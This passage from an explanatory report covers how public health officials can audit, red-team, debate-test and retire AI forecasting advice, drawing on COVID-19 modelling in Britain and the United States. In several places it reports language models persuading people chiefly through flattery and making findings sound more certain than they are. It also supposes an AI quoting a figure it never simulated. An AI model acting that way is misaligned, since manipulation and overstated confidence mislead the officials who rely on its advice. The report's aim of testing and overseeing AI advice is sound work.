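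Reproducing the 30% figure would take much longer, because the team needs a model with schools, households and contacts between age groups. If the team cannot reach a similar figure from the stated assumptions, the AI either left out some of its assumptions or did not use the ones it stated. In both cases, the department should stop quoting the figure.

When the advice comes from a program, the team can also audit the code. After Imperial College released the code for CovidSim, the model whose projections influenced British policy in March 2020, programmers criticised the code's quality and pointed out that repeated runs could give different results. An independent researcher then reran it and obtained results close to the published ones. The rerun settled the accusation that faulty software had produced the projections, but it could not show that the assumptions about the virus, or about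 how people would respond to restrictions, were correct.

A later uncertainty analysis varied the model's inputs. A few of the hundreds of inputs accounted for most of the variation in projected deaths, and the model considerably amplified the uncertainty in them. Even with varied inputs, the projections did not fit the observed deaths well, which suggests that the model's structure or the scenarios were also at fault. For a decision-maker, the most useful product of an audit is probably a short list of the inputs that most affect the result, because it shows what to measure next.

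This kind of audit requires code that can be rerun. EpidemIQs saves its scripts and results, so a team could check them as it would check a human group's. If a chatbot gave the 30% figure without running a simulation, there is no code to audit.

### Red teams

A red team is a group assigned to find out how a plan or piece of advice could fail. It is more demanding than the earlier checks because it takes experienced people away from other work, but it makes dissent an official duty, which also helps against groupthink among government advisers. In the invented state, the red team might look for a realistic set of facts under which closing schools makes the peak worse. It might also try to get the same AI to write an equally convincing case for keeping schools open. If that is easy, officials should give very little weight to the quality of the original argument.

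In experiments on trust, Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a language model were much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Team members should therefore write down their own view before they read the AI's argument, and work from its written output before they chat with it. People who enjoy effortful thinking also resisted persuasion better, so officials could consider this trait when choosing members.

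Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a long AI report and the other finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. This method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Both reviewers tend to miss the well-hidden ones, so the number remaining is likely to be higher.

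### A debate between AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge decides between them. Each AI is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge does not have to find them alone. Debate addresses the weakness in the experiments on trust, where people heard only one side.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether AI debate helps people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Human judges decided whether each claim was true after either a debate or a consultation with a single AI adviser. Debate made them significantly more accurate and better calibrated, including those who held strong beliefs beforehand. This is encouraging because officials often have strong views about measures such as school closures.

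The experiment gives less support for debates about policy. Its judges only had to decide whether verifiable claims were true or false, whereas the 30% figure cannot be verified or settled with a yes or no, and a debate on whether schools should close would also involve values. The judges were English speakers in the United States who were not a representative sample of that country, let alone of health officials. Language models that played people with particular backgrounds were also more accurate judges than the humans, so the debates contained information that the human judges failed to use.

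A department that tries this should break the advice into narrower questions whose answers the judge can look up when the debaters disagree, such as whether the studies that the AI cites measured hospital admissions. Both AIs should work from the same documents and quote the passages they rely on. They should then swap sides and repeat the debate, ideally before a second judge. If one AI wins from both sides, the judges are probably responding to its skill at arguing. The department can also stage a few debates on past questions with known answers to find out how often its officials pick the right side.

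Debate also fails if both AIs accept the same false premise, because neither has a reason to attack it. This is more likely when they are copies of one model.

### When several AIs count as one

If ten AIs give the same answer, their agreement is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. AIs from different companies may make the same mistakes, because their developers use similar methods and the AIs may have learned from much of the same text.

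The formula that shrank a long list of state forecasts also applies to advisers, and it follows from the way errors average out. Suppose each of n advisers has a typical error of s, and any two of them have errors with a correlation of r. The variance (the square of the typical error) of their average is:

s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

For independent advisers, r is 0 and the variance is s² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the group is worth:

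n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent advisers. If each is typically off by 150 admissions, their average would be off by 120, compared with about 47 for ten independent advisers. Adding more advisers with the same correlation hardly helps, since even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

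The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, but there is evidence that models share some faults. Belem and colleagues tested five models from five different developers, and most exaggerated certainty more often than they understated it. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models make in the same direction. Products with different names may also share a model. Popular Information reports that the government built America.gov with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, so an official who consults all three may be getting answers from the same model twice.

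A department can measure how correlated its own AI advisers' errors are. For forecasts, it compares their past errors week by week. For yes-or-no questions, it counts how often two AIs are wrong together. If each is wrong on 20 questions out of 100, both will be wrong on about four if their errors are independent, but on about 14 if the correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, when the first AI is wrong, the second will give the same wrong answer 68% of the time.

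Money for extra AIs is therefore usually better spent on a different kind of adviser. Ten more AIs with the same correlation would raise the value of the group from 1.56 independent advisers to 1.61. One equally accurate modelling team with unrelated errors would raise it to 2.56, provided the department weights the team's answer separately instead of counting it as one vote among eleven. A human team that works from the same faulty admissions data as the AIs, or uses the same chatbot to write its code, would add less.

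## How governments used COVID-19 models

Officials who find independent modellers still have to use their results well. Britain had several world-class teams during COVID-19, yet ministers often misread their results or asked them the wrong questions. In the United States, many officials turned to a model that gave exact and comparatively hopeful numbers. Much of the trouble arose when officials used model results to make decisions, a step that AI advice also has to go through.

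### Report 9 and the first UK lockdown

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published the best-known model result of the pandemic in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The team adapted a simulation of influenza in which people infect one another at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. They assumed that the reproduction number would start at 2.4 and that 0.9% of infected people would die. The table gives their results for Great Britain.

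| Course of action | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining households and distancing the over-70s, for about three months | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: distancing for everyone, on and off for two years, plus other measures | 8,700 to 98,000 | From a quarter of capacity to about twice capacity |

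The figure of 510,000 deaths was a projection for a scenario in which nobody responded to the epidemic, which Ferguson and colleagues called "unlikely". But they also wrote that they "would predict" this number of deaths, which made the figure easy to repeat without mentioning the scenario. People have often cited it since as a failed forecast. The actual death toll cannot show that the projection was wrong, because Britain did not carry on as normal.

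In the invented state, closing schools and universities on top of the mitigation measures slightly lowered the peak but raised total deaths. The measures cut deaths by 49% without closure and by only 29% with it, a difference of about 100,000 deaths. Closure left more people susceptible when the three months ended, so a second wave followed. Under suppression, adding closure to distancing, isolation and quarantine instead cut deaths from 85,000 to 8,700. An official who asked whether closing schools saves lives could have got opposite answers from the same model, depending on what else the government planned to do and for how long.

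Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", although they had stated that they did not consider the ethical or economic implications of either strategy. Many people would have agreed that a quarter of a million deaths was worse than a long period of restrictions, but that is a value judgement that a simulation cannot establish.

Accounts differ on how far Report 9 moved British policy. The dates do not fit well with the common account that it shocked the government into a lockdown. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than previously estimated and that the existing approach risked overwhelming the health service. The government announced its first advisory restrictions on 16 March, the day Report 9 came out, and the lockdown a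 week later.

However, Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had already informed policy in the weeks before publication. They had reached their conclusion about mitigation only "in the last few days", after data from Italian and British hospitals doubled the expected demand for intensive care and the health service became more certain of its capacity. The simulation and the new data that went into it both clearly mattered, and nobody can say what ministers would have done with the data alone.

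### The IHME model and its exact numbers

Ferguson and colleagues also projected 2.2 million deaths in the United States if nobody did anything. By the end of March, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, had projected 81,114 US deaths by August. According to Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020), IHME's model predicted a peak on 15 April, with 2,271 deaths that day and a shortage of 61,509 hospital beds and 26,753 ventilators.

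Hospital systems and state governments had asked for the IHME model. A governor ordering ventilators has to know how many to order and when they will be needed, and the model estimated both. It also projected that the epidemic would peak within weeks and then decline, which officials probably welcomed.

IHME's projections were much less reliable than they looked. *Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020) explains that IHME fitted a curve to reported deaths without modeling transmission. It assumed that American deaths would rise and fall in the same pattern as in places where the epidemic had already peaked. The most complete curve came from the Chinese province of Hubei, where the restrictions were stricter than elsewhere. IHME also assumed that every region would adopt distancing measures, and that these would work equally well everywhere and stay effective throughout.

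Jewell and colleagues called the IHME model's "appearance of certainty" seductive when everyone badly wanted to know what was coming. They acknowledged that its uncertainty ranges were broad, but argued that they should have been even broader because IHME had not allowed for errors in the death counts or in its assumptions. Drawing a single line through the middle of each range made the projections look even more precise.

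IHME's projections for New York show how quickly an official could be misled. On 27 March, IHME projected 10,243 deaths there, with a range of 5,167 to 26,444. Three days later it projected 15,546, with a range of 8,016 to 22,255. The central estimate had risen by half, and the range had narrowed by a third. The new estimate was still within the old range, so an official who had planned for the whole range would have coped, but one who had planned only for 10,243 deaths would have been badly short.

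Schroeder (2021) argues in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* that critics were wrong to attack IHME for understating the epidemic, because its model made a conditional projection, not a forecast of what would actually happen. This is a fair defence of the model, but less so of how IHME presented it, since almost anyone would take a death toll for a named day as a forecast.

If Schroeder is right, the projections of 81,114 and 2.2 million deaths did not contradict each other, although one is 27 times the other. The first assumed strong measures everywhere and the second assumed none. But a politician who wanted to lift restrictions could quote the lower number and leave out that it depended on keeping them. Jewell and colleagues advised policymakers to look at several models and find out why they differed. These two projections differed mainly because they assumed different policies,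 and a governor could partly control policy.

### From several models to one statement

In Britain, most model results reached ministers through committees. Teams from Imperial, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick, Exeter and elsewhere took their work to SPI-M-O, a group of modellers who compared and challenged it. SPI-M-O then passed a joint view to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which weighed it with evidence from other fields. SAGE gave ministers a single consensus statement in its minutes. At first, SPI-M-O mostly discussed separate estimates from a handful of models. A UK government technical report describes how the modellers later developed methods for combining the estimates statistically.

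Ministers could instead have heard from each team. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a prime minister given a range of opinions would have asked which one to listen to, and so would have relied on one person's view. Hallett (2025), who chairs the Inquiry, accepts this argument in its report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, and judges that the consensus approach was effective on balance.

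Consensus took time, though people disagree about how much. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, put the delay at two days at most. Neil Ferguson described a much longer one in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Imperial published its first estimate of the share of infected people who die on 11 February 2020, but SPI-M-O did not include such an estimate in a consensus statement until after 1 March, because it wanted comparable results from several independent groups. Both accounts can be true, since writing a joint statement takes a day or two, while waiting for other teams to repeat an analysis can take weeks. In the invented state, where admissions grow by half each week, they would triple in the 19 days between 11 February and 1 March.

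The minutes also left out disagreement. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that presenting a single view gave ministers too few options and could look like groupthink. Another member, Leon Danon, said that two institutions, Imperial and the London School, dominated the group, which made its advice less robust. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, replied that he and Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, and that officials could observe the debates. But only the people at a briefing hear it, and Hallett doubts whether the officials generally felt able to challenge a statement that misrepresented the debate.

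Most SAGE minutes did not state how confident the group was in each conclusion, and Whitty said that they should have done so from the start. Hallett recommends that future minutes give the level of confidence, identify the main uncertainties and explain their causes. She does not ask for a record of every dissenting view, because she thinks that would take too long in an emergency. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) suggests publishing the minutes and the evidence as another safeguard against groupthink, so that outsiders can explain why the advice is wrong.

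### What ministers asked and what they understood

The committees' usefulness was limited by the questions they received. Vallance told the Inquiry that the government often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, and that requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Other requests were so vague that scientists had to clarify them first, which delayed the answers.

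The most damaging gap in SPI-M-O's work was on lockdowns, which it did not study enough. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School, said the group was slow to model them in detail because it was unclear whether "such radical measures were politically acceptable". The modellers had guessed what ministers would accept and spent less time on the rest. As a result, ministers had little analysis of a policy they adopted within weeks. Hallett attributes such caution partly to the government, which did not state its aims or limits clearly.

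Scientists rarely found out what happened to their advice. One said it often seemed to "disappear into a black hole". This protected SAGE from political pressure, but it also meant that its members could not correct a minister who had misunderstood them.

Ministers often misunderstood the modelling. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Vallance told the Inquiry that this was probably not unique to Johnson. Hallett finds that ministers in general did not understand the difference between a forecast and a scenario projection, even though SPI-M-O wrote explanatory papers and held briefings.

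This caused trouble in autumn 2020, when modellers drew up drafts of a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. The government used these drafts to help justify a second lockdown to the public. The press and some politicians then attacked the modellers because the numbers had not come true, even though the scenario assumed no countermeasures and the lockdown was one.

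Johnson did seek other views, meeting dissenting scientists and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, on 20 September 2020. Hallett rightly counts this meeting as a source of challenge. But the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the Inquiry found Johnson repeatedly changed his mind that autumn and England locked down only after losing control of the virus. Outside critics can expose a weak argument, but they can also give a leader who dislikes the official advice a respectable reason to delay. A meeting held without agreed questions or a later check on who was right does little to prevent this.

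### The Omicron scenarios

The sharpest British dispute over modelling came in December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread rapidly. On 15 December, SPI-M-O published scenarios in which the government kept only the modest Plan B restrictions. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022) compares these scenarios with the outcome. In the scenarios, daily deaths would peak at between 600 and 6,000, and daily infections at between 600,000 and 2 million. On 20 December, the Cabinet decided against further restrictions. Actual deaths peaked at about 285 a day, less than half the lowest figure in the scenarios. Reported cases peaked at 212,000, but this is a weaker comparison because many infections are never reported.

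Medley told the committee that one of several reasons for the error was that Omicron took less time than earlier variants to pass from one person to the next, which the modellers suspected but could not yet measure. When this time is shorter, the same rapid growth can lead to a much smaller wave, because each person infects fewer others. If infections double every three days, each person infects about 3.2 others on average when passing on the virus takes five days, but only 2 when it takes three. In a simple model, the first epidemic stops growing after about two-thirds of susceptible people have caught the virus, and the second after half.

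The other main reason was that people changed their behaviour as much as they had in earlier lockdowns, without being ordered to. SPI-M-O had not included this because its members did not know how to predict it. Danish modellers did allow for behaviour change and came closer. Camilla Holten-Møller, who led them, told the committee that their approach was otherwise very similar.

Critics focused on how severe the modellers assumed Omicron would be. In *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, the journalist Fraser Nelson pointed to a study in which the London School had assumed that Omicron was as deadly as Delta, the previous variant. JP Morgan had adjusted the study for milder disease and found that COVID-19 patients would need only a third as many hospital beds as at the previous winter's peak. Nelson asked Medley, the committee's chairman, why the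 modellers had not presented such a scenario. Medley answered, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision.

Nelson took this to mean that somebody had asked for bad outcomes only, which goes too far. *It's not true COVID-19 modellers look only at worst outcomes* (2021), an official article in The Times, states that one model covered severities from 10% to 100% of Delta's. In The Spectator's *SPI-M modellers* (2021), six SPI-M members wrote that they had given the government best and worst cases and everything in between. Sam Freedman, in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, adds that the journalists who "pounced" on Medley's remark worked for publications that had opposed many restrictions.

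But the critics had found a real weakness. Medley told the committee that the worst thing for him as chair would be the government asking why nobody had warned it how bad things could get. An adviser with that fear has much more reason to extend the range of scenarios upwards than downwards. Medley also said that the lowest scenario should ideally have been better than reality, and this time it was not.

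### The missing probabilities

The modellers had chosen not to say which scenarios were likely. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether this had left ministers without the help they needed, since they had to judge the probabilities anyway and knew less about epidemics. Medley replied that his colleagues could only guess, and that ministers would focus on any scenario the modellers singled out. The modellers had named a likely scenario the previous September and got it wrong. Holten-Møller's group had the same experience and also stopped naming likely scenarios.

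Clark had the better argument. One failed forecast is a poor reason to stop forecasting, and a range of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day is hard to use without some idea of where in it the outcome will probably fall. Medley divided the uncertainty into three kinds. The first was biological, such as the severity of the disease, and he said experts could have estimated probabilities for it if they had had time. The second was what the government would do, which needs no probability because ministers choose it. Only the third, public behaviour, is hard to estimate. Modellers could therefore give a separate range of likely outcomes for each policy and state how much of each range comes from guesses about behaviour.

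Two days after the Cabinet's decision, *Warwick Omicron Modelling* (Dyson and Keeling, 2021) set out projections for 13 policies. One kept Plan B, and the other 12 added restrictions at two strengths, with two start dates and three end dates.

The Cabinet got a judgement of likelihood from someone else, Raghib Ali, a doctor and epidemiologist at Cambridge. He told the committee that the education secretary, Nadhim Zahawi, had asked for his best estimate before the Cabinet met. Ali advised that the outcome would probably match the best scenario or be better, because people had cut their contacts in earlier waves and doctors in South Africa were seeing milder disease. He had supported the second lockdown in 2020, so he was not simply an opponent of restrictions. He was right, but his advice reached the Cabinet because a minister happened to know him, and the minister could as easily have consulted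 a confident adviser who was wrong.

Ali also pointed out that if the Cabinet had chosen a lockdown, the numbers would have looked like proof that it worked. By mid-January, cases, admissions and deaths were not far from what the modellers had projected with a near-complete lockdown. Since there was no such lockdown, the outcome instead shows that one was not needed to avoid the worst scenarios. It does not show that waiting was the safer choice on 20 December, when nobody knew how severe Omicron would be in an older population than South Africa's.

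That month, British officials also released an estimate of 200,000 Omicron infections a day without explaining it. The statistician David Spiegelhalter called this "number theatre". After Britain's statistics regulator intervened, the health agency published the reasoning behind the number.

### The Inquiry's own modelled deaths

The Inquiry concludes that the UK's response was "too little, too late", that the first lockdown should have started a week earlier, and that restrictions before 16 March might have shortened it or made it unnecessary. It rejects the claim that governments were wrong to impose the lockdown at all. It criticises the scientists, who, the BBC reports, underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and at first advised holding back restrictions until nearer the peak. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser at the time, accused the Inquiry of rewriting history and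 said that experts had "advised us to do almost nothing".

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* states that "modelling shows" a lockdown on or soon after 16 March 2020 would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a 48% reduction in first-wave deaths. This finding drew the most attention.

The number came from Ferguson's team. Tom Jefferson and Carl Heneghan, who had advised Johnson as a critic of restrictions, object in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as fact. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) calls the reduction "simply not credible". It cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns cut COVID-19 deaths by about 3% on average, and a cross-country comparison in which earlier measures did not lead to fewer excess deaths.

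Heneghan and Jefferson are right about the inquiry's wording. The 23,000 figure is a scenario projection, because nobody can observe what would have happened if England had locked down on 16 March. "Modelling suggests" would have been more accurate. The slip is awkward because the inquiry criticises ministers for reading scenarios as forecasts.

UnHerd's objection is weaker. Ferguson told the Inquiry that infections were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. At that speed they more than triple in a week, so a measure that stops growth a week earlier could plausibly prevent half or more of the deaths in the wave. The 3% is an average over many places and kinds of measure, and does not measure the effect of a one-week delay during rapid growth. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret, since governments that act early often do so because their epidemics look worst.

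The estimate depends on the team's assumptions about how well the lockdown worked, including its effect on people who had already begun to stay at home. It also covers only the first wave. The BBC notes that the Inquiry does not suggest a lower toll for the whole pandemic, and Report 9 had warned that the more successful a temporary suppression was, the larger the next wave could be without a vaccine. The estimate is reasonable evidence that delay increased deaths in spring 2020, but a poor guide to how many of the people saved by an earlier lockdown would still have been alive two years later.

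### The same faults with AI advice

AI makes it much easier for officials to find advice that supports what they already want to do. Johnson had to invite dissenting scientists to a meeting, and an inquiry could later find out who came. An official can ask a chatbot the same question ten times in private and keep one reply. If one reply in five favours the official's preferred decision, asking ten times gives an 89% chance of at least one such reply. Attaching every question and answer to the advice would remove most of the temptation to do this.

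Political choices would also be easier to hide behind an AI's recommendation. Report 9 recommended suppression and stated openly that it had not considered the economy. The invented state's AI recommends closing schools without showing how, or whether, it weighed lost lessons against hospital admissions. MPs could question Medley about what he had been asked and what he had left out, but they would have nobody to question if a minister announced that "the AI recommended it".

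AI could help most with the problem of narrow questions, because extra simulations would take little time. In early March 2020, Edmunds and his colleagues had only a few days, and they had good reason to skip a policy that nobody seemed willing to adopt. A department with an AI that writes and runs models could routinely include policies that look politically impossible, along with milder versions of the disease, though it would still have to ask for them. An AI may also answer a question that is too detailed for the evidence, whereas SPI-M-O's scientists would have sent such a question back.

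The effect on scenarios is harder to predict. A minister can ask an AI to explain doubling times repeatedly without embarrassment. But Belem and colleagues found that language models tend to make findings sound more certain when they rewrite them. A summary can also easily lose a condition such as "if nobody changes their behaviour". The department can guard against this by storing every projected number with its condition.

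AI might also make it practical to record dissent. Hallett objected to the time this would take, but a language model could draft a list of minority views within minutes of a meeting. The dissenters should check the draft, since they are most likely to notice if it understates their position.

A chatbot will also supply the probabilities that the modellers refused to give. Officials may welcome them, but a probability from an AI with no track record is no better than a guess. When Clark suggested that modellers must be better than lay people at judging which scenario was likely, Medley answered, "Quite possibly, but we have not tested that." A department could test this when a new variant appears by asking the AI, the modellers and its own officials for the probability that the disease is less than half as severe as before, recording their answers, and scoring them when the hospital data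 arrive.

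## Deciding what AI advice may settle and when to drop it

Before an epidemic begins, a health department should settle how far its decisions may rely on an AI's advice. Once admissions are rising, officials usually have a decision in mind and will be tempted to call a forecast decisive if it supports that decision and preliminary if it does not. Most of a department's uses of such advice fall into four grades.

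| Use | Example | What the department should have first |
|---|---|---|
| Background reading | A summary of research on the virus | Someone who has opened the sources |
| One voice among several | The AI's forecast next to an ensemble's | A lodged forecast, a known version of the AI and a first-day check |
| Trigger for a reversible step | Suspending elective surgery | About 20 scored forecasts, some from weeks of growth, intervals corrected for past coverage, and a threshold set in advance |
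| Basis for a coercive measure | Closing schools | Evidence from outside the AI on what the measure does, reruns by unconnected modellers, and a decision on values by an accountable official |

The requirements are stricter when a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo. Suspending surgery hurts patients who have to wait, but hospitals can rebook most of them. When schools close, children miss four weeks of lessons and their families have no choice. No forecasting record, however good, can justify closing schools.

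In the invented state, the two pieces of advice therefore get different grades, although they came in the same output. The department has 20 scored forecasts of admissions, so it can use the new one, with a corrected interval, to help decide about surgery. The claim that closing schools cuts the peak by 30% is at most one input among several and a reason to consult independent modellers.

When time is short, the department can justify accepting less evidence only for steps it can undo. In the first weeks of a new disease, no AI will have 20 scored forecasts, but the department could still take a cheap, reversible step if an independent source also supported it. If it had to decide about schools within two days, it could close them as a precaution, but it should say that this is the reason and not quote the 30%.

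Advice to carry on as normal needs as much evidence as advice to act. The AI's reassuring recommendation about surgery may be the more dangerous one, because officials could follow it without noticing that they had made a decision.

In practice, AI advice can also carry more weight than its grade allows. An official may describe the AI as one of several sources when none of the others arrived in time. To check for this, the department can ask whether it would have decided differently without the AI. If so, the advice triggered the decision, whatever grade the department gave it.

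### Whether to suspend surgery

Suppose that suspending elective surgery costs the state $2 million, including the harm to patients who wait. If admissions exceed the hospitals' limit of 1,000, having suspended surgery averts a loss of $16 million. The department pays the $2 million whether or not the surge comes. If it carries on, it loses $16 million with probability p, which is an average loss of p × 16 million. Suspending is cheaper on average when:

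p > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided = 2 ÷ 16 = 12.5%

This is called the cost-loss rule. The answer depends on whose probability the department uses.

| Source of the probability | Chance of more than 1,000 admissions | Average loss if surgery continues | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, as stated | 5% | $0.8 million | Carry on |
| AI, corrected for 60% coverage | 24% | $3.8 million | Suspend |
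| Ensemble | 25% | $4.0 million | Suspend |

Because the AI's record is short, with 12 hits in 20 forecasts, its true coverage could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, and the corrected chance from about 35% down to 14%. Even 14% is above the threshold, so the department should suspend surgery. Continuing surgery would be better only if the AI's true coverage were above about 83%. If its forecasts were independent, an AI that good would miss eight or more in 20 only about 1% of the time.

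The cost estimates are more open to doubt than the probability. If suspending surgery freed fewer beds than expected and averted a loss of only $8 million, the threshold would be 25%, and suspending would have about the same expected cost as continuing. The rule also treats 1,001 admissions and 1,500 as the same loss, though 1,500 would be much worse. It minimises the average cost over many such decisions, so a state that could not recover from one very bad week might reasonably suspend surgery at a lower probability.

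### Who should set the costs

An official who wants surgery to continue can justify it without disputing the forecast. Raising the cost assigned to suspension from $2 million to $4 million lifts the threshold to 25%, just above the corrected 24%. The department should therefore set the costs before it sees the forecast, and publish them.

Hospital managers can estimate lost income and staff time, and surgeons can estimate how many patients would get worse while waiting. Weighing a delayed hip replacement against an emergency patient without a bed is a value judgement, and the health director or minister who will answer for the decision should make it. Neither the AI nor its supplier should make that judgement, and modellers should not have to guess it, as British modellers did in early 2020 when they spent little time on lockdowns. The department should therefore ask the AI for the probability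 of more than 1,000 admissions, then use its own estimates and value judgement to decide whether to suspend surgery.

The rule helps much less with schools, because the loss avoided depends on the untested 30% figure. Suppose closure is worthwhile once the chance of overload reaches 20%, assuming it cuts the peak by 30%. If it cuts the peak by only 10%, and the loss avoided shrinks in proportion, the threshold rises to 60%. The department would be comparing a rough probability with a threshold that could be wrong by a factor of three.

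### How CDC withdrew its case forecasts

A department also has to know when to stop using a forecaster. CDC had to decide this about the US hub's forecasts of COVID-19 cases. Its real-time checks had found very low coverage as early as November 2020, but it kept posting the forecasts for another year. Lopez and colleagues write that repeated periods of low coverage in later surges led the agency to stop in December 2021. (CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling*, an archived web page, puts the end in February 2022.)

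Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who included the hub's leaders, explain that the hub had already cut its official case forecasts from four weeks ahead to two on 6 September 2021, and to one by 27 September. They had set no criteria in advance. After looking at the results, they adopted an informal rule that a forecast was fit to publish if coverage of its 95% intervals never stayed below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. Almost all the forecasts they suspended had failed this test.

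The rule sensibly allows one bad week but not four in a row, which suggest a lasting fault. Reich and colleagues also checked the forecasts against the baseline. But they chose the rule after seeing which forecasts had failed, so the rule's agreement with their decision is not evidence that it would work on new data.

If CDC had adopted such a rule in 2020, it would probably have withdrawn the three- and four-week forecasts months earlier. Officials who rely on their own discretion tend to delay this step because forecasts become accurate again between waves. Reich and colleagues warn that long-range forecasts can look accurate for many months before another run of failures. An official who reviews them in a quiet month will see a good recent record and little reason to withdraw them.

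A coverage rule would have helped less with Omicron. The hub had kept its one-week case forecasts in September, presumably because they were still doing well enough. The last set CDC posted, in December, scored worse than any before it. Coverage is calculated from past forecasts, so it cannot show a failure in the first week of a new kind of wave. To act that early, CDC would have needed a rule suspending the forecasts when a fast-growing variant appeared, whatever their recent scores.

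The withdrawal left the public without an official case forecast for most of the Omicron wave. The loss was probably small because the last forecasts had been so poor, but people still wanted a number. Becker's Hospital Review's *3 COVID-19 forecasts to know this week* gave readers a case forecast from a single institution, the Mayo Clinic, next to CDC's forecast of 900 to 11,600 hospital admissions a day, a range few hospitals could have planned around. When a department withdraws a forecast, it should name what to use instead, or officials may pick something that nobody has checked.

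CDC handled the announcement well. In its notice, in HHS's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), CDC stated that more case counts than expected had fallen outside the forecast intervals at every horizon. It also listed the forecasts still available and promised to keep collecting case forecasts but not summarise them until their performance showed sustained improvement. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub kept producing ensemble case forecasts until February 2023, so researchers could still score them.

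"Sustained improvement" is vague, though. Reich and colleagues had been more specific, writing that the evidence would probably have to cover both the rise and the fall of another wave to convince them. This standard makes sense for a forecaster that fails when trends change, but it can keep a repaired system out of use for months.

### When to stop using an AI

A single state cannot copy the hub's rule, because it gets one hit or miss a week where the hub got more than 50. It can count misses over a longer period and add conditions that do not depend on scores. The department should stop relying on an AI's forecasts when any of these happens:

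- three of the last ten 95% intervals have missed
- the supplier changes the model version, or will not confirm which version is running
- a new variant appears, or admissions grow faster than in any week the department has scored
- hospitals change what they count as an admission, or a large backlog enters the data
- the forecast passes its expiry date

If the forecasts are independent, an AI whose intervals have their stated coverage has about a 1% chance of missing three or more times in any ten. The chance is 83% for an AI with 60% coverage and 32% for one with 80% coverage. The rule therefore catches bad intervals reliably but takes longer to catch mediocre ones. Forecasts that overlap in time will cause more false alarms, but a false alarm does little harm if the department has an ensemble to use in the meantime.

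The AI in the invented example would already have failed this test. Eight of its 20 forecasts missed, so either the first ten or the last ten must include at least four misses. The department should therefore stop using the AI's stated intervals, but it can still use the corrected interval, which already allows for the misses.

A new model version is the condition most likely to cause disputes, because suppliers will describe their updates as improvements. M-25-21, the 2025 memorandum on AI in federal agencies from OMB, the White House budget office, defines a modification as significant if it changes the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations become misleading. A department cannot know this before testing the new version, so it should treat every version change as significant. It should go back to treating the AI's advice as one input among several, and restore the AI's earlier role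 after the new version has made forecasts alongside the old one for some weeks.

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's guide to checking analysis, recommends an expiry date, or "sunset date", after which nobody should use a model or its results. A forecast of admissions in two weeks should expire when next week's count arrives, because a newer forecast can then replace it. Without an expiry date, the figure of 900 could stay in briefings long after the situation had changed.

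Dropping the AI should not automatically reverse a decision based partly on its advice. If the department drops the AI because the supplier updated the model three days after the state suspended surgery, the hospitals are still just as full. The department should review the decision using the ensemble, and keep lodging and scoring the AI's forecasts so that it can resume using the AI if they prove accurate enough.

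### The written record and the person responsible

The Government Analysis Function recommends a decisions log that records each decision, its date, the reasons for it, and who signed it off. For surgery, the entry should also contain the AI's full answer and version, the original and corrected intervals, the ensemble's forecast, the costs and threshold, any dissent, and the date of the next review. The whole entry fits on one page. Anyone who later asks why the state cancelled operations can then see what officials knew at the time.

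US federal rules on keeping such material have a gap. In 2026, the National Archives advised agencies in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. An answer's status depends on factors such as whether the agency relies on it in a decision or circulates it. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that use for "personal convenience" is exempt from the retention rules.

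This is reasonable for someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph. But if an official asks about school closures ten times and relies on one answer, the agency might be legally required to keep only that answer. A health department should keep all ten anyway.

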